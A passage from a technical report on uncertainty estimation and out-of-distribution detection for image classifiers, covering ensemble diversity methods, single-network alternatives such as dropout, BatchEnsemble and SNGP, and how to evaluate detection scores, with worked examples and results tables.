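Collections like ImageNet are so varied that it is hard to say which images would count as outside data. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore apply the D-BAT penalty to the training images themselves and concentrate it on the difficult ones. If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on image $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the current batch of training images, the penalty for that image has the weight

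$$a_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}.$$

For losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 6.8. The pressure to disagree is therefore strongest on the image that the ensemble gets wrong. The average weight in a batch is $1/\bar\ell$, which is small early in training, when the losses are high and are a poor guide to which images are hard. It grows as the fit improves and reaches 100 at an average loss of 0.01, so the pressure to disagree can become strong even though the ensemble has almost fitted the data.

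Two shortcuts reduce the computation the method needs. Each training step compares one random pair of members instead of all pairs. The members also share a large image network pretrained on a broader dataset, and training updates only the last two layers of each member. An experiment with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images took between 2 and 12 hours.

To detect unfamiliar images, Rubinstein and colleagues introduce the Predictive Diversity Score. It takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adds these values up:

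$$\mathrm{PDS}=\sum_c\max_m p_m(c).$$

Their formula also divides by the number of classes, but they report values without this division, which wouldn't change the order of the scores. If each member is certain of one class, the score is the number of different classes chosen. If all members make the same prediction, the score is 1, however spread out that prediction is across the classes. For two members, the score is 1 plus the distance that ERD uses. For example, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) score 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and their distance is 0.4.

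They report that this score outperformed many other detectors, but the ensembles used to compute it differ greatly. They chose one ensemble for how well it detects new classes and another for how well it detects corrupted images. The table gives the average number of different labels the five members assigned, with the Predictive Diversity Score in brackets.

| Ensemble chosen to detect | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
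|---|---|---|
| New classes | 1.36 (1.54) | iNaturalist: 4.68 (4.06); OpenImages: 4.11 (3.53) |
| Corrupted images | 5.00 (3.98) | Mild: 5.00 (4.16); severe: 5.00 (4.46) |

Members of the first ensemble mostly agree on familiar images and disagree on new classes, as a designer would hope. Members of the second choose five different labels even for ordinary images. At most one can be right, so their average accuracy can't be much above 20%. Only small differences in their probabilities still separate corrupted images from clean ones. Training needs no outside data, but choosing each ensemble by its results on the unfamiliar sets requires knowing in advance which kind of input will matter.

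The method also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs difficult for image classifiers. With 50 members, it reached 50.6%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary members and 42.5% for members trained with varied settings. All these ensembles shared the same fixed layers, which limits how much ordinary members can differ. An ordinary ensemble with no shared layers would be a stronger baseline but would require much more computation.

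Like CreDRO's reweighting, this method needs at least a few exceptions in the training set, such as a cow on sand in the toy case, because it can't supply combinations that the data lack.

### When the batch doesn't match later inputs

Methods that use real unlabelled inputs all depend on those inputs resembling the ones the system will later receive. A batch can fall short by containing too few novel inputs or the wrong kind.

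ERD needs at least a small group of novel inputs to learn from, so Țifrea and colleagues advise against using it for rare, isolated anomalies. If a batch contains no novel inputs, early stopping should leave all the members close to the single network they started from, and they may disagree even less than the members of a plain ensemble. The absolute number of novel inputs can be fairly small, however. With a batch of 500 familiar and 500 novel images, a five-member ERD ensemble reached 87% on the CIFAR-10 task and 79% on CIFAR-100, measured on the batch itself.

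Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled data of the right kind and of a different kind. They trained two members and reported the accuracy of the member that did better on validation data. The table compares that accuracy under ordinary training and under D-BAT.

| Training data | Unlabelled data like the test data | Unlabelled data of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matches the label | 12% → 90% | 27% → 90% |
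| Digits joined to pictures of clothing | 53% → 95% | 53% → 89% |
| Digits joined to pictures of vehicles | 50% → 73% | 50% → 58% |
| Tumour images from several hospitals | 80% → 93% | 80% → 89% |
| Household objects | 50% → 51% | 52% → 52% |

In the joined pictures, the digit and the object both predict the label during training, but only the object does in the test. When the unlabelled pictures showed animals and other objects instead of cars and lorries, D-BAT lost about two thirds of its advantage. The results for coloured digits barely worsened, perhaps because any digits in random colours show that colour and shape can vary separately. So the unlabelled data need to separate the features that will later conflict, but they don't have to match later inputs in every respect. In the first three rows, the misleading features no longer predicted the label in the validation data either, so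 choosing the better member required labelled examples of the changed conditions.

In a milder test of this kind, ERD was trained with a batch of clean images and then evaluated on corrupted images of the same novel CIFAR-10 classes. Its average AUROC was 91% to 93%, compared with 82% to 85% for a plain ensemble. Because the batch had contained these classes, the result doesn't show how ERD would respond to a disease that first appears a month after training.

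A batch can also make the detector react to irrelevant changes. When the batch contained mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ERD separated them from clean ones with an average AUROC of 96%, compared with 68% for a plain ensemble. ERD also reached 76% on a newer set of images designed to match CIFAR-10. Both sets show known classes, and a classifier may label many of the images correctly. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machine could therefore get many alarms about patients with familiar diseases.

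The comparisons behind these methods also differ in what they gave their baselines:

| Method | Additional data | Did the baselines have the same data? |
|---|---|---|
| ERD | A batch, half of it novel | The batch classifier did; the plain ensemble didn't |
| D-BAT, uncertainty test | Images of five other classes | No |
| DivDis, tumour images | Images from another hospital, and a few labels to choose a head | They had unlabelled images |
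| Random labels | Unlabelled familiar inputs | The plain ensemble didn't |
| Sample Diversity | Random noise only | No collected data were involved |
| Hard training examples | None | Two rivals had an extra set of unlabelled images |

In the tumour-image comparison, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital, while the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images reached 86.7%. This is better evidence for DivDis than its wide lead over methods that didn't use unlabelled images. D-BAT reached 88.8% in a similar set-up, and the gap between it and DivDis is within the variation between runs.

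Before relying on any of these methods, a designer can test the central assumption by dividing the known kinds of novel input into two groups, putting one in the unlabelled batch and holding the other out until the final test. The baselines should include a plain ensemble and a batch classifier. If the method beats them only on the group it trained with, the designer needs to retrain it whenever a new kind of input appears. Retraining is feasible for a hospital that reviews its images weekly, but not for a car that has to recognise a new obstacle immediately.

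## Estimating uncertainty with a single network

A car's computer may have time to run only one network on each camera image, and a large model may cost too much to train five times. Some single-network methods make the network produce several predictions and use the disagreement between them as an uncertainty score. Others train or build the network to give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction.

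### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Designers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. For a new input, one runs the network $T$ times, each time dropping different units, and treats the results as the predictions of $T$ members. In regression, the variance of the combined prediction is

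$$\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_t(f_t-\bar f)^2,$$

where $1/\tau$ is a noise variance that is the same for every input and the second term is the spread between runs.

Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, but the approximation covers only the networks that one can make by switching off units in a single trained network. The spread therefore depends on the dropout rate and on the size of the weights and inputs. In the two-weight model from the start of this report, suppose that each input has a probability $q$ of being dropped and that the inputs that remain are scaled up to compensate. The variance of the output is

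$$\frac{q}{1-q}\big(w_1^2x_1^2+w_2^2x_2^2\big).$$

If $q=0.1$, training sets both weights to about 0.47. The variance is then 0.10 at the unfamiliar input (2, 0) and 0.20 at the familiar input (2, 2), so a detector would rank the familiar input as more uncertain. The variance would remain even if more data determined both weights exactly.

In deep networks the spread often grows on unfamiliar inputs, but Tangsali and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed. The spread also depends on the choice of network. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide far beyond the data, ordinary dropout gave an absurd forecast with confidence, while Monte Carlo dropout gave an equally absurd one with a wide margin of uncertainty. But for a network with a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), they plotted a band of eight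 standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that the dropout rate controls both how strongly dropout regularizes the network and how large the estimated uncertainty is, so tuning the rate for accuracy also changes the uncertainty. Tangsali and colleagues used concrete dropout, a variant that learns a separate rate for each layer. This avoids a long search for good rates, but the spread of the predictions may still need rescaling on held-out data.

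### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave the members one shared set of weights and a small set of their own. If $W$ is the shared weight matrix of a layer, member $i$ uses

$$W_i=W\circ(r_is_i^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are two lists of numbers that belong to that member. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024. The members can run side by side in one large batch, which saves time on hardware with spare capacity, although the amount of arithmetic still grows with their number.

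Each member can rescale a whole row or column of $W$, but it can't change one weight independently of the others. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) proves that the combinations of weights available to such members are a vanishingly small part of those available to independent networks. The members could still disagree. A member could switch off part of the network by setting some of its multipliers to zero, and two members could in principle use entirely different parts.

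In practice, training kept them together. Zamyatin and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used four members, or four dropout runs, for each method. They used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Mutual information, familiar | Mutual information, unfamiliar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | – | – | 89.3% |
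| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 88.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 88.8% |
| Plain ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 92.4% |

BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about a twentieth as much as the plain ensemble's, and its other results were close to a single network's. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and predictions. The AUROC figures, however, are based on the confidence of the averaged prediction, not on disagreement. BatchEnsemble's disagreement was tiny but still about five times as high on house numbers as on familiar images, so ranking inputs by disagreement might work better than the table suggests. The dropout results also need care because Zamyatin and colleagues used dropout only for prediction, while Gal and Ghahramani's argument assumes dropout during training.

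Wen and colleagues had reported much better results. On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble reached 80.3% accuracy, against 78.3% for a single network and 81.0% for a plain ensemble. They used wider networks and trained them for much longer, which Zamyatin and colleagues consider the main reason for the difference. Wen and colleagues also found that BatchEnsemble's members were about as diverse as independent networks when training data were scarce, but less diverse when data were plentiful. With little data, the weights stay closer to their random starting values, which differ between members.

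Zamyatin and colleagues improved detection by letting each member rescale individual convolutional filters in finer detail. Disagreement on house numbers rose from 0.010 to 0.043 and AUROC from 88.8% to 91.1%, but accuracy fell to 93.1%.

### Several inputs at once

A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network keeps its members separate by training each to label a different input. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) changes only the first and last layers of an ordinary network. During training, a network with three members receives three unrelated images at once and has to label all three. The second and third images contain nothing that helps to label the first, so each output learns to ignore the other images. At test time, the network receives the same image three times, and the average of its outputs is the prediction. The changes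 add less than 0.1% to the network's weights and computation, and each prediction takes only one run.

Havasi and colleagues checked that the members separate. They varied one input image at a time and recorded which of the network's 8,190 internal values changed. Almost every value changed with only one of the images, so the members occupied different parts of the network. The members' predictions on CIFAR-10 were as diverse as those of independently trained networks. By contrast, outputs that shared a single input image made nearly identical predictions.

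The members divide the network's capacity, so each becomes less accurate as their number grows. Other researchers had found that one can often remove 70–80% of a network's connections without losing accuracy, which suggests room for three or four members. On ImageNet, which leaves less spare capacity, Havasi and colleagues sometimes gave both members the same image during training so that the members could share features. Their measurements of diversity come from familiar images, so they don't establish that disagreement between members would identify unfamiliar ones.

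### Whether diversity terms help more when members share weights

If sharing weights removes disagreement between ensemble members, a diversity term has more disagreement to restore. Mehrtens and colleagues tested this with five-member versions of plain ensembles, BatchEnsemble, and TreeNets. In a TreeNet, the members share their early layers and split into separate branches. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three runs, for telling familiar images from a set of ImageNet photographs. Sample Diversity is their term computed on noise images, and ADP is the term computed on training images, both described earlier.

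| Design | CIFAR-10, no term | ADP | Sample Diversity | CIFAR-100, no term | ADP | Sample Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 91.9% |
| TreeNet | 94.7% | 95.2% | 99.5% | 79.9% | 69.5% | 87.7% |
| BatchEnsemble | 92.8% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 49.7% | 59.5% | 61.4% |

On CIFAR-10, Sample Diversity raised BatchEnsemble's score by six points and the plain ensemble's by almost nothing, but the plain ensemble was already within two points of the maximum. On CIFAR-100, the plain ensemble gained as much as BatchEnsemble, though some of the results varied by more than ten points between runs. Accuracy on corrupted images did not rise more in BatchEnsemble than in the plain ensemble.

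Calibration supports the idea most clearly. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ADP lowered BatchEnsemble's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.032, but raised the plain ensemble's error to that same level. So the term corrected calibration error caused by weight sharing, a problem the plain ensemble did not have. A diversity term can also reduce the number of members needed. Under heavy corruption, a TreeNet or BatchEnsemble with two members and Sample Diversity did better than the same design with five members and no diversity term.

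### Training on known outliers

A designer who has examples of unfamiliar inputs can teach one network to be unsure about them. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\ln p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_c\ln p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

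The second term is lowest when the network assigns equal probability to all $C$ classes. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30. The term rises to 4.15 when the network assigns 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten passes through the data with λ = 0.5, which they chose using separate validation outliers. For the CIFAR datasets, they took the training outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images after removing all CIFAR images. They tested the networks on other sets of unfamiliar images. The last column gives the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

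| Familiar data | AUROC | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 97.8% | 34.9% → 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 87.9% | 62.7% → 38.5% |
| Photographs of 365 kinds of scene | 66.5% → 90.6% | 63.5% → 28.2% |

Such a broad collection probably contains images similar to those in many of the test sets, which makes the task easier. But the method also helped when the outliers did not closely match the test images. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. The method also worked for text. With Wikipedia sentences as outliers, a newsgroup classifier's AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7%. The baseline in all these tests was a similar network trained without the outliers, so they don't compare outlier exposure with a plain ensemble.

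The outliers seem to need real variety. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise instead, the classifier memorised the pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of image. Mehrtens and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy on corrupted images. Their TreeNet with Sample Diversity reached 54.5% with noise and 52.0% with real photographs. Their goal was to label distorted pictures of known classes, and noise may resemble those pictures more closely than real photographs do.

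A few familiar images among the outliers do little harm. If they make up a tenth of the outlier set, then with ten classes and λ = 0.5, the optimal probability for the true class of a clear familiar image falls from 1 to 0.96.

### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

A network trained with outlier exposure gives the same flat prediction for a familiar but ambiguous image as for an unfamiliar one. Prior networks and evidential networks can distinguish these cases because they output a distribution over the class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class, and the average probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. A larger sum means a narrower distribution. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) describe the earlier coin of completely unknown bias, while (50,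 50) puts nearly all the weight close to one half. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the mutual information score falls from 0.193 to 0.005.

Malinin and Gales introduced prior networks in 2018. The designer chooses a target distribution for each kind of input, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from it:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{familiar}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha^*_y)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big).$$

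Here $\alpha^*_y$ is a narrow target centred near the true class, such as (100, 1, 1) when the first of three classes is true. The target for outliers is the flat distribution. A later version swaps the two distributions inside the divergence, which Gillis and Trappenberg say improves the uncertainty estimates.

Evidential networks do without outliers. The amount by which the parameters exceed 1 counts as evidence, and one common form of the loss is

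$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))}\big[-\ln\pi(y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the label, and the second penalises evidence.

The main criticism is that the size of the evidence comes from this penalty and not from how much the network has learnt. Consider an input for which two classes are equally likely, and leave out the penalty:

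| Parameters | Expected loss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| (5, 5) | 0.746 | 0.048 |
| (50, 50) | 0.698 | 0.005 |
| No spread at all | 0.693 | 0 |

Since $-\ln\pi$ is convex, any spread around the average raises the expected loss. Training therefore favours unlimited evidence, whether the data contain ten examples like this one or ten million. With the penalty, the best parameters for a sufficiently flexible network are

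$$\alpha_c=1+\frac{q_c}{\lambda},$$

where $q_c$ is the frequency of class $c$ for that input. With λ = 0.1, they are (6, 6). A Bayesian who starts from (1, 1) and adds one for each observed label would reach (6, 6) after ten examples, five of each class. The network gives the same answer after a million, because λ fixes the total evidence at $1/\lambda$. Each training example supplies a label and never a correct distribution over probabilities, so the labels can't correct this.

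This agrees with the weaknesses that Gillis and Trappenberg list for evidential methods: sensitivity to the penalty, difficulty in setting the scale of the evidence, and overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. The overconfidence arises because no term in the loss covers such inputs, so the network extrapolates.

Evidence with the wrong scale could still be lower on unfamiliar inputs, and a detector needs only a useful ranking. The linear ensemble discussed earlier ranked inputs correctly even though its variances were far too small. Whether the evidence also ranks inputs correctly has to be tested for each network. A stronger response is to supply the missing information about familiarity. Prior networks do this with outliers, so they depend on how well those outliers represent later inputs. Posterior networks, a third type, estimate how densely the training data cover each region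 of the network's internal features and reduce the evidence where coverage is thin. Both methods can make the score more useful for detection by adding information about familiarity that the evidential loss does not provide.

### Distance-aware networks

The density estimate in a posterior network relies on unfamiliar inputs having unusual features, which the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to ensure. SNGP replaces the last layer of a classifier with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on an input's distance from the training data, and restricts the earlier layers to roughly preserve distances between inputs.

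Suppose there is a single noise-free training example with features $h_0$. For a common choice of Gaussian process, the variance at features $h$ is

$$1-\exp\big(-\|h-h_0\|^2/\ell^2\big),$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale of distance. The variance is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. An ordinary last layer multiplies the features by weights, so its scores can grow, and its confidence with them, as the features move away from the data. SNGP instead shrinks the scores where the variance $v$ is high. For two classes, a standard approximation divides the score by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$. A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if $v=0$ and 0.86 if $v=10$.

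These methods fail if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one. In the two-weight model, a network can fit the training data with a single feature, $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The unfamiliar input (2, 0) then has the same feature value as the familiar input (1, 1), so the distance between them is zero and the Gaussian process assigns it no extra uncertainty. If the network also keeps $(x_1-x_2)/2$ as a feature, the distance is 1. Tangsali and colleagues describe the same risk for the Gaussian process they attached to their network for car shapes.

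Spectral normalisation limits how much the weights of a layer can stretch a vector. Many modern networks consist of layers that add a correction $g(h)$ to their input $h$. If $g$ changes the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, then

$$(1-c)\|h-h'\|\;\le\;\|h+g(h)-h'-g(h')\|\;\le\;(1+c)\|h-h'\|,$$

so two different inputs can't end up with the same features. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten layers with $c=0.5$ could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. The distances must also be worth preserving: a change of lighting can alter more pixels than the difference between a car and a lorry.

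According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP matches a plain ensemble in calibration and detection while using close to the same resources as one network. They caution that such methods are sensitive to architecture and training, and that one network can't represent the different solutions that independent ensemble members learn.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods with a plain ensemble of five networks. Resource use is shown as a multiple of a single network's. The ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs come from Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey. They are only a rough guide because they are based on published results from different datasets.

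| Method | Training | Each prediction | Stored weights | Outliers needed | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | No | High |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 1 | 4 to 8, one per run | 1 | No | Medium |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 1.5 to 4 | About 1.3 in time on parallel hardware | Up to 1.1 | No | Low |
| MIMO | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | No | Low to medium |
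| Outlier exposure | 1 plus a short fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | Yes | Not rated |
| Evidential network | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | No | Medium |
| Prior network | About 1, plus the outliers | About 1 | About 1 | Yes | Medium to high |
| SNGP | Slightly over 1 | About 1 | About 1 | No | Medium to high |

Monte Carlo dropout takes less training and storage than an ensemble, but not necessarily less time at prediction. Wen and colleagues found no significant difference between 8 and 128 runs on corrupted images, but even eight runs take more computation than an ensemble of five networks. If dropout acts only on the last layers, the earlier layers need to run only once, but Gillis and Trappenberg report that this recovers only part of the benefit.

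BatchEnsemble's training time depends on how much data each member receives. Wen and colleagues divided every batch among the members and trained for 50% longer. Zamyatin and colleagues gave every member all the data, and training took 61 minutes, compared with 15 for a single network and 75 for four independent ones. Their version saved a great deal of memory but little training time. The survey's low rating for BatchEnsemble is based on their study, while its rating for MIMO is inferred from the method's structure, not from direct tests of detection.

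No method is best in every case. Tangsali and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, concrete dropout and a plain ensemble on simulations of cars, and tested some of them on aircraft wings and crashes. The ranking depended on the dataset and on what the engineers wanted from the uncertainty estimates. For an existing classifier, outlier exposure is a sensible first choice if varied and realistic outliers are available, because it needs only brief fine-tuning. Without outliers, SNGP has the better published record but requires a new network, while Monte Carlo dropout is easy to try on any network trained with dropout. If it is feasible to use two or three networks, a small plain ensemble is also worth comparing.

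## Testing whether the scores flag unfamiliar inputs

Most detection results so far come from the researchers who proposed each method. To find out whether a method works on a new task, a designer has to score inputs the system was not trained on and count how often the score flags them. The choice of test inputs and of score can affect the result as much as the choice of method.

### A test procedure

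Several of the steps below follow rules from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark of about 40 detection methods for image classifiers.

1. Decide whether known classes under changed conditions should raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues run two tests on ImageNet. In the standard test, the familiar images are ordinary ones. In the "full-spectrum" test, they also include corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes. Every current method struggled with the full-spectrum test.

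2. Collect several unfamiliar sets, some near and some far, and report each group separately. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, OpenOOD's near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and its far sets show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Remove any image that shows a known class. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet. They also excluded two popular sets with obvious artefacts, which make the unfamiliar images trivially easy to detect.

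3. Keep the test classes out of training and tuning. One group of unfamiliar inputs is for choosing settings such as λ, another for the final test, and no class should appear in both. Any outliers used in training need classes of their own too. Some earlier researchers chose their settings on the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers shared classes with the test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

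4. Set the threshold on held-out familiar inputs, for example at the score that 95% of them stay below. This needs no unfamiliar inputs, so it is also possible when the system goes into use. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the share of familiar inputs that the threshold really flags has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points around 5%. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 2.2 points.

5. Compute several scores from the same predictions: total entropy, average member entropy, mutual information and the energy score described below. This costs almost nothing once the members have run.

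6. Include a single network that is about as accurate as the ensemble, as well as an ordinary member. Without the larger network, it is impossible to tell whether the ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs better because it has several members or because it is a better classifier.

7. Repeat the training with new seeds. Zhang and colleagues trained most methods three times. One method's AUROC on the far sets for CIFAR-10 averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of more than 15 points.

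Published values of FPR@95 need careful reading because researchers define the metric in two ways. Zhang and colleagues define it as the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Setting that threshold requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### Which score to compute

Xia and Bouganis compared several scores for a plain ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, which have a standard 50-layer design. The table gives averages over their nine sets of unfamiliar inputs.

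| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, highest class probability | 84.5% | 66.6% |
| One network, entropy | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| One network, energy | 88.6% | 47.7% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 88.1% | 57.5% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 90.2% | 43.4% |

Mutual information, the only score in the table that measures disagreement alone, did worse than the entropy of a single network. Its FPR@95 on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, was 90%, compared with 59% for the single network. Removing mutual information from the total entropy, which leaves the average entropy of the members, hardly changed the result.

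The energy score uses a network's raw class scores $v_c$, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_c\exp v_c(x).$$

Higher energy means a more unfamiliar input. If one class score is much larger than the others, the energy is close to minus that score. The raw scores (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) produce the same probabilities, about 0.987 for the first class, because the softmax ignores any constant added to every score. Their energies differ, at −10.01 and −5.01, because energy depends on the overall size of the scores, which the probabilities don't preserve. For an ensemble, Xia and Bouganis computed each member's energy and averaged the results.

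Switching one network from entropy to energy improved detection slightly more than training four more networks and using total entropy. But total entropy did better on the set whose classes most resembled the familiar ones, with an AUROC of 79.7% compared with 77.6% for averaged energy.

### Why mutual information fails, and when it works

As the earlier examples showed, mutual information is highest when each member gives high probability to a different class. Suppose that, for a familiar photograph of a dog that could be either of two breeds, one member assigns (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9). The total entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0.37. If both members spread their probability evenly over ten classes for an unfamiliar photograph, the total entropy is 2.30 and the mutual information is zero. The unfamiliar photograph therefore ranks as more uncertain by total entropy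 but less uncertain by mutual information.

Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information tended to be low for unfamiliar images that the ensemble members were individually unsure about. Familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member entropy had similar mutual information. Close-up pictures of textures were a partial exception. Their mutual information was slightly higher than that of familiar images, and total entropy flagged them better than average member entropy did.

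Mutual information can still be high when the members' entropy is high. Its maximum for five members is ln 5, or 1.61. With 200 classes, the members would reach that maximum if each spread its probability evenly over a separate group of 40, and their average entropy would be ln 40, or 3.69. Members of a plain ensemble rarely divide the classes this way, presumably because similar training leads them to spread their probability over the same classes.

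The clearest exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. This set consists of unfamiliar images selected because a trained network labelled them with confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble's members are also confident on such images, which allows them to disagree strongly. The selection also puts entropy at a disadvantage, since it favours images for which a similar network had low entropy. Mutual information may therefore be a useful second check on inputs that the members label confidently.

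The ensemble still detected unfamiliar images better than a single network scored the same way, even though disagreement between members was a poor score. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member as a separate detector. Suppose images with an entropy above 1 count as unfamiliar. If an unfamiliar image has an entropy of 0.6 for one member and 1.8 for another, the first member misses it, but the average of 1.2 is above the threshold. If a familiar image has entropies of 1.3 and 0.3, the first member raises a false alarm, but the average of 0.8 doesn't. Averaging helps because the members make different mistakes about which images are unfamiliar, which they can do even when they predict the same class for an image.

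Xia and Bouganis support this account with the same convexity argument that applies to averaged class predictions. If a linear formula turns each score into a probability that the input is unfamiliar, averaging the members' scores gives an NLL no higher than the members' average NLL. This doesn't guarantee a better AUROC, but the measured improvements are consistent with the argument.

### How many flags are right

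The best score in the table, averaged energy, had an FPR@95 of 43%. Suppose that a system with this detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The threshold flags 57 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only about one flag in ten is right. The proportion depends strongly on how common unfamiliar inputs are:

| Unfamiliar inputs in 10,000 | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Flags that are right |
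|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,850 | 250 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 570 | 450 | 56% |
| 100 | 57 | 495 | 10% |
| 10 | 6 | 500 | 1% |

AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in every row, so neither metric reveals the problem. Under the second definition of FPR@95, a value of 43% would mean that the detector flagged 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs but also 4,257 familiar ones, so only 2% of its flags would be right.

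Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises how the two vary as the threshold changes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends it when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Precision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so an AUPR from a test set that is half unfamiliar is a poor guide to performance when only one input in a hundred is unfamiliar.

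The right threshold also depends on what happens to flagged inputs. If staff can review 100 of the 10,000 inputs, the relevant measure is how many of the 100 highest-scoring inputs are unfamiliar. To be right on half of its flags while catching the same 57 unfamiliar inputs, the detector in the example could flag only about 0.6% of familiar inputs. Ten reviews for each new disease may be acceptable in medical screening, but a car that brakes at every flag would need far fewer false alarms.

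### Disagreement at equal member uncertainty

Xia and Bouganis's ensemble made errors on 16.3% of familiar images and its members on 19.0%, so some of its advantage in detection may come from being more accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined both accuracy and the members' own uncertainty more closely. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by

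$$U(p)=1-\sum_c p(c)^2,$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and highest when every class has the same probability. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_mU(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c\big(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Abe and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, each with five members. The shifted images showed the familiar classes under other conditions, such as blur, fog or a new source of photographs. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images than on the familiar ones, as earlier studies had found. But when they compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

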